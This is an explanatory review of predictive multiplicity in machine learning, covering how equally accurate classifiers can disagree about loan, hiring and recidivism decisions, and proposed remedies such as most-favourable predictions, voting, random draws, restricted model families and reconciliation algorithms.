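Creel and Hellman's conclusion changes when many organisations use the same rule, because a rule that wrongly rejects someone may then exclude them from much of a job market. They call systems that make uniform judgments across a sector "algorithmic leviathans". They report that over a third of the large American companies in the Fortune 100 screened candidates with software from one provider, HireVue.

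Sharing a classifier can make a candidate much more likely to be rejected by every employer. Suppose ten employers use equally accurate classifiers, and 30% of all such classifiers would reject a certain candidate. If each employer picks its classifier independently at random, the expected number of rejections is three, and the chance that all ten reject the candidate is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten share one randomly picked classifier, the expected number of rejections is still three, but the chance that all ten reject the candidate is 30%.

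Creel and Hellman locate the wrong in this systematic exclusion, which severely limits a person's opportunities. The exclusion would be troubling even if the rule predicted performance well, but it would then have some justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Standard fairness tests may fail to detect the problem, because a classifier can have equal error rates across groups and still reject the same individuals at every company.

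Disagreement between classifiers can therefore protect people from being rejected everywhere. It can't help a candidate whom every equally accurate classifier rejects, however, and Ganesh and colleagues note in their review that different models may still exclude the same people if they share some components. They distinguish hiring, where a rejected candidate can usually apply elsewhere, from law and medicine, where people often face a single decision with no equivalent alternative. A prisoner seeking parole, for example, can't apply to a different parole board.

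Black and colleagues discuss a study of 500,000 credit files in which the scores from three credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points for 29% of consumers. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale had cited the study as evidence of arbitrary assessment. A consumer with one low score may have had a better chance with a lender that used another bureau, but could also ask why the low score should count. The 29% figure does not measure multiplicity directly, since the bureaus may have held different information or differed in accuracy.

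The two concerns can also conflict. If all lenders chose from the same class and that class were cross-model fair, the complaint about model choice would no longer apply, but an applicant refused by one lender would be refused by every other.

### Arbitrary and random choices

Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices from random ones. A choice is arbitrary if it is made without consideration, and the person making it may not know there were alternatives. Choosing at random means deliberately leaving the result to chance, and that decision needs a reason. For example, a lottery may be a fair way to allocate public housing among people who need it equally.

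Suppose one lender trains classifier b with default settings and never looks for another. A second lender identifies all four classifiers, concludes that it has no reason to prefer any of them, and draws b by lot. Both lenders refuse the same people, but the first can tell them only that b was accurate. The second can tell an applicant in (1,0) that three of the four classifiers would have approved them, so they had a 75% chance of approval before the draw, and can explain why it considered a draw appropriate.

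With the draw, the lender's reason is no longer accuracy alone, so the complaint's first premise no longer holds. Whether that answers the complaint adequately depends on the case for using chance. A lottery is easiest to defend when there is too little of something for everyone with an equal claim, so a lender with enough money to approve everyone in the disputed group would need another justification. Creel and Hellman also accept that a lottery can rest on a reason, since a lender may sincerely believe it is the fairest way to allocate loans.

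### What Canadian law would protect

*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024), written by lawyers and computer scientists, examines the legal position of individuals. It first describes harms beyond a single refusal. A candidate who can't tell what counts in a hiring model's decisions will struggle to decide which jobs to apply for. If an employer tells the candidate to gain more experience and then updates its model, the new model may require another degree instead, wasting the candidate's effort.

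Under Canadian law, a person who alleges discrimination has to meet a three-part test from the Supreme Court case *Moore v. British Columbia*. They must show that they have a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact. A person whose only complaint is that another accurate model would have selected them does not meet this test.

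Ganesh and colleagues argue that the result could differ if multiplicity affected a protected group more than others. They imagine an employer in Ontario with two models that perform equally well and satisfy the same measures of group fairness. The models recommend the same majority candidates but different minority candidates. The minority's overall chances are no worse, but its members find it harder to predict their results and plan accordingly. Ganesh and colleagues think courts should treat this as an adverse impact, which the employer would have to justify. They cite no case in which a court has done so.

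If one model dominates a sector and rejects the same people everywhere, without disadvantaging any protected group, they consider the result deeply unfair but not legally discriminatory. They suggest that competition law might help, for instance by stopping a developer from being the sole owner of its training data. But if rival companies then trained on the same data, their models might reject the same people.

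### How people judge multiplicity

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed American adults to test whether non-experts share these concerns. First, 199 participants helped rate 18 possible uses of AI by how much was at stake and how uncertain the outcomes were. The main survey covered eight of these uses, including tumour detection, tax audits, job probation and airline seat upgrades, and each of its 358 participants considered one.

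After a short lesson on multiplicity, participants read about a model that agreed with human experts most of the time. They rated its fairness by responding to four statements on a seven-point scale. They then learned of a second model that agreed with the experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and they rated the first model again.

The average rating did not change significantly (p = 0.70), and the change did not differ significantly by stakes, uncertainty or whether the task involved a reward or a punishment. But agreement with the two statements about fair or good outcomes fell by 0.12 points, while agreement with the two about whether using the model was appropriate rose by 0.13. These shifts differed significantly from each other, although both were small and Meyer and colleagues had not planned to compare them. All participants learned about the second model,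 so the survey can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

Participants had much clearer views about what to do when the models disagreed. Each saw eight pairs of methods, some with a small extra cost, and picked one from each pair. A method would win half of its comparisons if people had no preference for or against it. Leaving the decision to a human expert won 79.5%, more than any other method, and its lead was larger when the stakes were high. Choosing at random won 27.9%. Many participants had suggested a human decision-maker in their own words before they saw the methods.

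Meyer and colleagues also found that participants disliked keeping the first model and ignoring the disagreement, though they usually preferred this to a random choice. Black and colleagues' distinction would suggest the opposite preference. Both methods may seem equally unpredictable to someone who faces a decision only once, and Meyer and colleagues speculate that people value the accountability of a fixed model. The survey did not ask participants why they held their preferences.

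Participants also judged a hypothetical system without being put in the position of the unsuccessful applicant or learning whether the two models disagreed about them personally. Meyer and colleagues expect people who knew this to rate the system as less fair, but they did not test it.

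## Should each person get the most favourable prediction in the set?

An applicant whom an equally accurate classifier would have approved has no complaint left if the lender approves them too. Marx and colleagues suggested that developers consider giving favourable predictions to people who receive conflicting ones, and Sokol and colleagues turned this idea into a rule. For a multiplicity class F_ε, with 1 as the favourable outcome, the most-favourable rule is

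f*(x) = the maximum of f(x) over all f in F_ε.

It approves a person if any classifier in the class approves them, and refuses them only if every classifier does.

In the loan example, each cell has at least one classifier that approves it, so f* approves all 100 applicants. These include the 50 who repay and the 50 who default, so recall is 100% and specificity is 0%. Accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, the same as if f* refused everyone.

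This result undermines the argument for the rule. Applicants could demand approval because the classifier that favoured them was as accurate as the one the lender used. But f* is less accurate than either, so it is outside the class of equally accurate classifiers that justified the demand. It may also be outside the family. Sokol and colleagues give an example with straight lines that each misclassify one point. The boundary of f* follows one line to where it crosses another, then follows the second. No linear classifier can have this boundary because it bends, and f* misclassifies two points.

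However, accuracy doesn't always fall. Under the threefold penalty for wrong approvals, only b and c tie for best. Then f* approves exactly the 50 applicants who repay, so it classifies all 100 correctly, which no linear classifier can do.

The difference lies in who gains approval. Suppose f* approves u people, out of n, whom the deployed classifier refused, and a share q of them would repay. Then

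change in accuracy = u(2q − 1) / n.

Accuracy rises if more than half of the newly approved people would repay. If b is deployed and all four classifiers are tied, f* approves 75 more applicants than b, a third of whom repay, and accuracy falls by 25 percentage points. If only b and c are tied, f* approves 25 more applicants than b, all of whom repay, and accuracy rises by 25 points. Under the threefold penalty, f* is an improvement only if more than 75% of the newly approved people would repay.

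### Effects on recall and specificity

Sokol and colleagues prove two propositions about f*. The first is that its recall is at least as high as that of any classifier in the class, and its specificity is no higher. If any classifier f in the class approves an applicant, f* does too, so f* can differ from f only by approving more people. Approving more applicants who would repay raises recall, and approving more who would default lowers specificity.

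The second proposition concerns a class so flexible that, for every possible person, at least one classifier in it approves them. The most-favourable rule then approves everyone, so it has 100% recall and 0% specificity. Its accuracy equals the share of people who would repay, however accurate the individual classifiers are.

Suppose 100 versions of the classifier that copies the most similar training case are each wrong about a different one of 100 people, 50 of whom would default. Every version is 99% accurate. But each defaulter is wrongly approved by one version, so f*, which gives each person the most favourable prediction, approves everyone and is 50% accurate. The loan example shows that a rigid family of classifiers can produce the same outcome if its members make errors on different people.

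The outcome of the rule also depends on how many classifiers a developer finds, because adding a classifier to the set can create approvals but never remove them. If one developer trains 50 models and another trains 5,000 from the same class of models, they may treat the same applicant differently under the rule. An applicant whom only the second developer approves could complain that their result depended on how many models each developer trained, which is as arbitrary as the original choice of classifier.

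### Accuracy on three data sets

Sokol and colleagues built f* from the OpenML models at each accuracy level. It was less accurate than those models in almost every case, by up to 15%. The exception was German Credit, where f* improved on models with accuracy below 70%.

The size of the favourable class explains the exception. On German Credit, 70% of people have good credit, so a rule that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time. Approving more people therefore tends to raise accuracy when the original models are less than 70% accurate and to lower it when they are more accurate than that. On Adult, only 24% of people belong to the favourable class, so each additional approval is much more likely to be a mistake.

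The largest losses are a poor guide to what would happen with the best available models. The best models for both credit data sets agreed about everyone in the split that Sokol and colleagues examined most closely, so f* would have changed no predictions there. A search beyond the models on OpenML could still have found more disagreements and moved f* further towards approving everyone.

### The lowest-risk policy in Catalonia

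Singh and Castillo got a much better result with the 78 scoring systems they built as possible replacements for RisCanvi, the Catalan prison risk assessment. Their "lowest-risk policy" gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. For a yes/no prediction, this is the most-favourable rule, since a prisoner gets a prediction of no recidivism if at least one model predicts it.

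They compared the policy with the ten base models their search started from, using data on people released in 2019. A positive prediction is unfavourable here because it classifies someone as a future recidivist. A false positive is a non-recidivist who receives a positive prediction, and a false negative is a recidivist who receives a negative one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of recidivists classified correctly and the share of non-recidivists classified correctly.

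| | Base models (average) | Lowest-risk policy | RisCanvi as now used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% | 5.2% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% | 84.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% | 55.3% |

The two error rates moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, but they apply to groups of different sizes. Of the 1,881 people in the test set, 29% reoffended. The lower false positive rate therefore meant about 200 fewer wrong predictions for non-recidivists, while the higher false negative rate meant about 77 more for recidivists. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from this difference in group size, which is why balanced accuracy barely changed.

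Results on the training data support this explanation. About 55% of the people in that data were recidivists, and the policy lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 72.3%. If the same error rates had applied to a population with 29% recidivism, accuracy would have risen from about 75% to about 79%.

Accuracy is also a weak test when one outcome is this common. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 71% of the test set, almost as often as the policy was. RisCanvi comes close to predicting this, since it misses 84.3% of recidivists. The policy's advantage over RisCanvi appears only in balanced accuracy.

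All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, which limited how much the policy could change. The requirements Singh and Castillo placed on their models may have helped to keep the disputed share small. With a family of models flexible enough to single out any prisoner, the same policy would have classified everyone as low risk.

Singh and Castillo give another explanation for the improvement. Their training data included recidivists released between 2015 and 2018 but no non-recidivists from those years, because it takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended. Models trained on too many recidivists are likely to overestimate risk, and choosing the lowest score partly corrects for that. Raising the threshold of a single model might have had a similar effect, but the comparison did not include this.

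It included three other ways of resolving disagreement between models: combining them into an ensemble, drawing one at random for each person, and assigning the highest risk score. The lowest-risk policy had the highest balanced accuracy of the four. Differences in error rates between groups were comparable as long as the models were within three percentage points of the best error rate found.

#### The case for leniency in prisons

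Singh and Castillo appeal to *favor rei*, the principle of resolving doubt in favour of the defendant, as well as to accuracy. They argue that the principle suits punitive decisions, where the individual suffers if the risk is overestimated. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour before release, so it already allows for some doubt. Laypeople and experts also tend to overestimate the risk of recidivism.

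Another argument is that prisoners shouldn't have to find the favourable model themselves. They usually can't see the scoring rule, and they lack the data and expertise to show that an equally good rule would have rated them lower. Singh and Castillo describe their policy as a "built-in appeal", because it automatically grants what a successful objection would have obtained. Different prisoners may get their scores from different models, but staff can trace each score to a single set of points.

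These arguments apply only if one outcome is better for the person even when it is the wrong prediction. In tumour detection, reporting a healthy result whenever one of 50 networks finds no tumour would deny treatment to patients who need it.

### Who pays for the extra approvals?

If approvals are unlimited, nobody whom the deployed classifier approved loses that approval under the most-favourable rule. Replacing one classifier with another, by contrast, usually pits similar individuals against each other, according to Ganesh and colleagues' study of Canadian law. For example, moving from b to c gives loans to applicants in (1,0) and takes them from those in (0,1), whereas f* gives loans to both.

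Giving each person the most favourable prediction may still harm others. In the loan example, 50 of the 100 borrowers default under f*. If every loan is for €1,000 and defaulters return nothing, the lender has to charge the other 50 borrowers 100% interest just to recover its money. In the prison example, those harmed are the victims of crimes that a more cautious assessment might have prevented. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this trade-off with public safety, although their policy would miss far fewer recidivists than the tool now in use.

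The rule may be impossible to follow when the number of places is fixed. Suppose an employer can interview ten people, and the top tens of two equally accurate models have six names in common. Fourteen candidates are then in at least one top ten, so the employer must turn away four of them, and f* provides no way to choose which. For such settings, *Allocation Multiplicity* describes a measure from Watson-Daniels and colleagues that counts a person as affected if any good model would place them among the top k.

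### Building a rival model

A lender could also wait for applicants to find the favourable classifiers themselves. Sokol and colleagues describe a contest in which someone who receives an unfavourable prediction tries to build a rival classifier from the same multiplicity class. If the rival's prediction is favourable, they have grounds to challenge the decision. The developer tries to prevent this by shrinking the disputable region, and Sokol and colleagues expect this pressure to improve the original model.

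They suggest several ways to make the contest practical. Affected people could work together, as volunteers have done to audit online advertising. Claimants would need training data to build a rival model, but the developer could score that model on a hidden validation set, as organisers of machine learning competitions do. The developer could also publish a separate set of unlabelled cases, so that outsiders could look for conflicting predictions without learning anyone's true outcome. A large and representative validation set would help the developer, because fewer rivals would perform as well as the original model on it.

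Leaving applicants to search for a favourable classifier themselves would favour those with money and technical skill. It would also encourage claims that have little to do with the strength of a person's case, because a relaxed standard of accuracy allows each classifier a few extra errors, and an applicant needs to find only one classifier that makes an error in their favour.

#### How many people could find a rival?

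Rival models may be easy to find. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies people and companies that look for a model that serves their interests. For each of four data sets, the researchers trained more than 2,000 models of standard types and kept those that performed no more than 1% worse than a reference model, measured by the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The table shows the share of people for whom at least one remaining model reversed the reference model's decision. In the last column, models also had to meet standards for how well they ranked people, how closely their probabilities matched outcomes, and how evenly they treated groups.

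| Data set | Reversible, one measure | Reversible, several measures |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| German Credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

On German Credit, 26 models were enough to reverse decisions for nearly half of the 200 people tested. The figures count reversals in both directions, so not all of these people would benefit from a challenge. Results also depend on the tolerance, and allowing models to be 5% worse raised the share on HELOC from 12.8% to 61.9%. Chou and colleagues found that stricter tests of performance reduced the scope for strategic selection but did not eliminate it.

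Companies can also exploit multiplicity. A lender facing a complaint could search for an equally accurate model that supports its refusal and present it as confirmation. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models, so anyone reviewing a contested decision can use the version that made it. For one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, they recommend pre-registration, committing to a procedure before seeing its results.

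#### What does one favourable model prove?

A favourable model is weak evidence if somebody had to search for it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes that decision-makers draw comparison models at random, without regard to the affected person's data, from those their own development process could plausibly have produced. They would then tell the person how often these models disagree about that person's prediction.

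They call a decision "epistemically correct" if it is the one that the true probability for someone with those recorded facts would support, given the decision-maker's own threshold. Suppose a share p of the plausible models approves an applicant and a share 1 − p refuses them. One of these two answers must be epistemically correct. A randomly drawn model therefore gives the wrong answer with a probability of at least

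min(p, 1 − p).

If 30 of 78 models approve an applicant, the estimated minimum probability of error is 38%. If only one does, the estimate is about 1%. The most-favourable rule would approve both applicants, although the evidence for reconsidering the first decision is much stronger. The estimate assumes that the deployed model was drawn at random and that there is no good reason to think it better than the others. A high estimate shows that the decision is doubtful but does not show which answer is correct.

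Past outcomes may help us choose between conflicting predictions. The Reconcile algorithm, from *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), finds a group of people for whom two models predict substantially different probabilities. It compares both predictions with what happened to similar people in the data and corrects the model that was further off on average. It repeats this until the models largely agree. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), each correction can only improve accuracy.

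For example, suppose a lender's model gives a group of 200 past applicants a 40% chance of repaying, while the rival model a claimant cites gives them 70%. If 66% of the group repaid, the algorithm raises the lender's predictions for the group by 26 points, and claimants similar to those applicants may qualify for a loan. If only 38% repaid, it lowers the rival model's predictions, and the refusals stand. The test can't be used when the models disagree about only one person, because one person is too small a group.

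A claimant who chooses the rival model carefully still has an advantage. When Chou and colleagues chose a rival to reverse a particular person's decision, both models gave the reversed decision after reconciliation about two to seven times as often as when the researchers chose the rival at random. Part of this difference is expected, because a random rival often already agreed with the original decision.

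European law may give people some access to this kind of evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this right means little without information about conflicting models, but they present this as an interpretation of the law. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when a company and an applicant have opposing interests.

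### Restricting the family

Sokol and colleagues recognise that f* can make a classifier useless and that flexible families encourage opportunistic claims. They prefer to restrict the family using domain knowledge, for example by requiring that a higher income never reduces an applicant's chances. A smaller family produces fewer disputed cases, so f* approves fewer people whom the deployed classifier refuses. They add that simple, constrained models are easier to understand, which matters when the stakes are high.

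This can remove all disagreement in the loan example. If the lender decides in advance whether each fact may only help or only hurt an applicant, each of the four possible combinations leaves exactly one of the four classifiers.

| Fact x₁ may only | Fact x₂ may only | Remaining classifier | Cells approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | help | a | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
| hurt | help | b | (0,1) |
| help | hurt | c | (1,0) |
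| hurt | hurt | d | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) |

Under any of these restrictions, f* is the same as the remaining classifier, its accuracy stays at 75%, and no equally accurate classifier in the class gives anyone a different prediction. But choosing the restriction amounts to choosing the classifier. An applicant in (1,0) whom b refuses can no longer cite c as an equally accurate alternative, and has to question the lender's assumption that x₁ could only hurt an applicant.

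The lender can't justify its restriction by accuracy, since all four restrictions allow the same 75%. It needs independent knowledge about borrowers, for instance that x₁ records a missed payment. In this example, the data contradict all four assumptions because whether either fact helps or hurts depends on the other. The lender would do better to widen the family to include decision trees with two questions. The larger networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained on retinal scans and breast ultrasound images likewise disagreed less than the smaller ones, so a narrower family is not always the better remedy.

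Restrictions may also leave much of the disagreement in place. Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adding requirements during model selection does not overcome multiplicity in deep learning models, which have so many adjustable parameters that very different settings can satisfy the same requirements.

A developer that sets the restriction has an incentive to choose one that protects the model it already prefers. Sokol and colleagues' standard favours narrow model families, regardless of why they are narrow. Freiesleben and colleagues' approach gives a developer less freedom, because the comparison set includes every model its actual process might have produced. A lender that normally tries several kinds of model with many settings could not claim after a complaint that it had considered only one.

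Officials or domain experts could set the restriction instead, but their expectations may be wrong too. Singh and Castillo required risk scores to move in the direction that prison staff would expect. The Justice Department researchers who helped them label the data took no part in modelling decisions, so the modellers still chose the restriction. Marx and colleagues prefer to resolve conflicts case by case, with input from the people affected, rather than prescribe one general method.

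The timing of a restriction matters as much as who decides on it. If a lender adds one after a complaint, it might be a response to a particular applicant, which can't be true of one announced before training. Pre-registering the family would show which kind it was. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in areas including credit, hiring and criminal justice. They found no setting in which developers had to pre-register how they would choose a model.

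## Can averaging, abstaining, random choice or further criteria settle the disagreement?

A lender that does not want to approve every applicant accepted by at least one classifier needs another way to decide disputed cases. It can combine the classifiers' predictions by voting, pass the case to a person, pick a classifier at random, or add criteria until fewer classifiers are tied.

### Averaging

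In the loan example, a majority vote among the four classifiers works perfectly.

| Cell (x₁, x₂) | Votes to approve | Majority decision | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 of 4 | refuse | default |
| (0,1) | 3 of 4 | approve | repay |
| (1,0) | 3 of 4 | approve | repay |
| (1,1) | 1 of 4 | refuse | default |

The vote is right about all 100 applicants, which no linear classifier can be. It also lets the lender answer the complaint about arbitrary choice. An applicant in (1,1) can still point out that classifier a would have approved them, but a is right about only 75 applicants, so the lender has a reason to prefer the vote.

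Voting works here because the classifiers make their errors on different people, so three correct classifiers always outvote the one that is wrong. If three classifiers instead each misclassify 20 of 100 people, the accuracy of their vote depends on how those errors overlap.

| How the errors fall | People the vote gets wrong |
|---|---|
| On 60 different people | 0 |
| Independently of each other | about 10 |
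| On the same 20 people | 20 |
| On 30 people, with exactly two classifiers wrong about each | 30 |

In the last case, each classifier is more accurate on its own than the vote.

With real data, the gain can be small or absent. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) trained several types of model on four data sets: Adult, COMPAS, and two sets of US census data, one on whether people had moved and one on how long they travelled to work. For each data set, they kept the 25 models with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not). The table compares the accuracy of three methods with that of averaging the 25 predicted probabilities.

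| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Mobility | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +0.1% | +0.1% | −0.8% | −0.5% |
| Best single model | +0.4% | +0.4% | −0.1% | +2.6% |
| Random model for each person | −1.0% | −3.3% | −1.2% | −4.2% |

The best single model beat the average on three of the four data sets, which suggests that the models shared many of their errors.

Voting may still be worthwhile for consistency. Black and colleagues note that the majority prediction disagrees least, on average, with a randomly chosen model. They recommend majority voting for central authorities such as governments, which have a special legal duty to decide consistently.

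Majority voting leaves some arbitrariness because the result depends on which models vote. If 55% of the models that training might produce would approve an applicant, a single random model refuses them 45% of the time. A vote among five random models refuses them 41% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 16% of the time. The result also depends on how often training produces each classifier. If 60 of 100 training runs produce classifier a, the majority vote always matches a's prediction, so its accuracy is also a's 75%.

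A vote is also harder to explain than a single model. Three classifiers refuse applicants in (1,1), but for different reasons: x₁ counts against them under b, x₂ under c, and both under d. The short rule "approve if exactly one fact holds" describes the vote in this example, but a combination of 25 models will rarely have such a simple description. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training an interpretable model to imitate the combined predictions, but an imperfect imitation may again change some applicants' decisions.

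### Abstaining

A lender can also send disputed cases to a person. The two classifiers from earlier are each wrong about ten of 100 people and share six of those errors, so they disagree about eight people. Each is right about four of those eight, which is no better than a coin toss.

A reviewer who is right about six of the eight raises overall accuracy from 90% to 92%, while one who is right about only three lowers it to 89%. Even a perfect reviewer can't raise it above 94%, because the reviewer never sees the six shared errors.

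Whether a reviewer can beat a coin toss depends on what information they have that the models lack. Suppose 52% of applicants with a certain record repay. A reviewer who sees only that record can't expect to be right more than 52% of the time. To do better, they need further information, such as a recent payslip or an explanation for a missed payment.

In the four-cell example, the dispute has a different source, and old records are enough to settle it. A reviewer could decide every case correctly by looking up how past applicants with the same two facts had fared. But the lender could build the same lookup into its model instead, and it would have little choice, since the classifiers disagree on all 100 applicants and would otherwise leave every case to the reviewer.

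*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* assumes that the reviewer labels every case correctly. It finds that using several models lets fewer errors escape review, but this means fewer wrong decisions only to the extent that reviewers are reliable. "Learning to defer" methods address this by taking the reviewer's predictions or expertise into account when deciding which cases to pass on.

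Review takes time and money, and its burdens may fall unequally. In Marx and colleagues' data on violent rearrest, African Americans would have gone to review about twice as often as white people if every conflict had triggered a review. The survey by Meyer and colleagues suggests that the public may prefer a human decision-maker, but reviewers may also disagree, so the outcome could depend on who reviews the case.

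### Random choice

A lender can pick one classifier at random and use it for everyone, or pick again for each applicant. If all four loan classifiers are equally likely to be picked, a given applicant's chance of approval is the same under both methods, but the overall results differ.

| | One draw for everyone | A fresh draw for each applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval in (0,1) and (1,0) | 75% | 75% |
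| Chance of approval in (0,0) and (1,1) | 25% | 25% |
| Number of loans | 25 or 75 | about 50 |
| Accuracy | exactly 75% | 75% on average |
| Applicants with identical records | always get the same decision | may get different decisions |

Fresh draws make the lender's total more predictable but lead to different decisions for identical applicants. Applicants can also improve their chances by reapplying. Someone in (1,1) who applies three times has a 58% chance of at least one approval, unless the lender keeps the result of the first draw.

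Black and colleagues think that choosing a new model at random for each prediction suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show. If 70% of models predict that a user prefers credit card advertisements and 30% predict that the user prefers car advertisements, the user would see a mixture in those proportions. A majority vote would show only credit card advertisements.

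One proposal for hiring and lending is that each company independently draw one model at random and keep it, so that the same applicants are not rejected by every company, which is Creel and Hellman's concern. If the companies all used the same majority vote of the models, those applicants would again be rejected everywhere. This could also happen if companies bought the same model from one vendor or relied on the same credit scores.

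Choosing a model at random can reduce accuracy. In the comparison by Haghighat and colleagues, drawing a model for each person was 1% to 4% less accurate than averaging. In the loan example, a draw gives 75% accuracy and a vote gives 100%, so a lender that could use a vote needs a reason to use a draw instead. A draw is at least deliberate, unlike a choice nobody thought about, but the odds still depend on which classifiers the lender includes.

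### Further criteria

A developer can instead look for a reason to prefer some of the tied models. Black and colleagues propose a "meta-rule", a documented list of requirements for the model. In their example, a loan model must be over 95% accurate, use only information about recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups.

The developer would justify each requirement and record how far money, staff and data limited the search for other models. An applicant or regulator could then judge whether the search was reasonable. Black and colleagues also want the requirements to describe results directly. A developer that wants small racial disparities should make small disparities a requirement, since removing a suspect feature may not produce them.

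A criterion helps only if the tied models differ on it. Statisticians often choose between models using scores meant to identify which will perform best on new data. Marx and colleagues point out that choosing this way can't improve performance in the four-cell example, where all four classifiers do equally well.

Adding a criterion may still leave many models to choose from, even when the models differ on it. On the COMPAS data for rearrest, Marx and colleagues took linear classifiers within one percentage point of the lowest error rate and compared how much their accuracy differed between African Americans and other groups. They found 102 for which this difference was also within one point of the smallest. Some of the 102 may make nearly the same predictions, so we can't infer from the count alone how many people they classify differently.

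Marx and colleagues support secondary criteria that reflect a genuine goal, but not ones that a developer adopts only to break the tie. A lender that chose b over c because b comes first in the alphabet would have a single classifier, but applicants in (1,0) would have no better answer than before. Black and colleagues expect that several models will usually satisfy a meta-rule, and recommend a vote or a random draw among those models.

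### Using disagreement to correct the models

All four responses leave the models as they are. The Reconcile algorithm instead uses disagreement to find and correct a model's errors, and it can test a claimant's rival model against past outcomes. A lender can't observe any individual's probability, but it can estimate the average for a large group.

Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein set out the full procedure in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. It requires two choices at the start: a gap γ, above which two forecasts count as conflicting, and a share α of people below which remaining conflicts are acceptable. It then works as follows:

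1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than γ. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Split these people into two groups, according to which model gives them the higher probability.
3. In each group, subtract each model's average forecast from the actual rate. Square the difference and multiply it by the group's share of the population. Pick the group and model with the largest result.
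4. Add the difference, rounded slightly, to that model's forecast for everyone in the group, so that its average there is about right.
5. Go back to the first step with the corrected model.

The procedure has to end because every correction lowers a model's Brier score by a minimum amount. As long as it continues, the larger of the two groups contains at least a share α/2 of the population. The models' average forecasts for that group differ by more than γ, so at least one of them is off by at least γ/2. Without rounding, correcting the average lowers the Brier score by the group's share times the squared error, so the improvement is at least

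(α/2) × (γ/2)² = αγ²/8.

Rounding reduces the guaranteed improvement per correction to αγ²/16. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so two models with initial scores B₁ and B₂ need at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αγ²) corrections. This limit can be very high, such as 12,800 when both scores are 0.2, the gap γ is ten points and the share α is 5%. In tests on five data sets, however, *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* found that the procedure quickly made two models' predictions almost identical.

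#### What agreement does and does not guarantee

The loan classifiers show how much the result can depend on the starting models. Here an approval counts as a forecast of 1 and a refusal as a forecast of 0, and rounding is ignored. Classifiers b and c disagree about (0,1), where c is wrong, and about (1,0), where b is wrong. After one correction to each, both are right about all 100 applicants.

Classifiers a and b disagree about (1,0) and (1,1), and a gives the higher forecast in both cells. The procedure therefore treats these 50 applicants as a single group and, because half of them repay, changes both models' forecasts for all of them to 50%. The models now agree, and their Brier scores have fallen from 0.25 to 0.125, but the agreed forecast is wrong for every applicant in the group. The choice between a's original decisions and b's now depends on the lender's threshold, since approving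 people at exactly 50% reproduces a's decisions and refusing them reproduces b's.

Reconciling the result with c and then with d separates the two cells and produces a perfect forecast. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* uses this kind of repeated reconciliation to combine many models. One accurate model is enough to make the combined model accurate, whereas several poor models can make a simple average less accurate.

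Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. The four-way tie in the loan example is compatible with this because it exists only among linear classifiers. Reconciled models may fall outside their original family, as the majority vote does. A lender that must use a linear classifier, perhaps because it is easier to explain, would still face the tie.

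The data used for corrections must be new, because a model may fit its training cases so closely that its errors don't show there. The procedure also needs large groups, so the models can still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% for whom two reconciled models still disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving people like Kasey the more favourable forecast, which is feasible when there are few of them. The lender would then be using abstention or the most-favourable rule after all, but for far fewer people than if it had applied them from the start.

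### Reducing disagreement among many models

Haghighat and colleagues adapted this idea to their sets of 25 models. Their pairwise reconciliation starts with the models that disagree most on the validation set. For each pair, it takes the larger of the two groups in conflict, identifies the model with the worse Brier score there, and shifts that model's forecasts by

λ × (actual rate − model's average) + (1 − λ) × (average of all models − model's average).

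The weight λ sets how much the correction depends on actual outcomes rather than on the models' average forecast. Suppose a model's average forecast for the group is 40%, the actual rate is 66% and the average of all the models is 60%. With λ at one half, the correction raises the model's forecasts for the group by 23 points. The method keeps a correction only if it lowers the model's Brier score on the group by a minimum amount. It then applies the same shift to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

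A second method, local patching, corrects one model at a time. For each new case, it finds similar cases in the validation set and checks whether the model's errors on them are mostly in the same direction. If they are, it shifts the forecast to compensate, as long as this does not worsen the Brier score on those cases.

The third method, outlier correction, finds people whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average forecast, reverses those outcomes in the training data, and retrains the models. This makes sense if the records contain mistakes, but a surprising outcome can be true. If 5% of a high-risk group repay their loans, reversing their outcomes means retraining the models on data in which nobody in the group repays.

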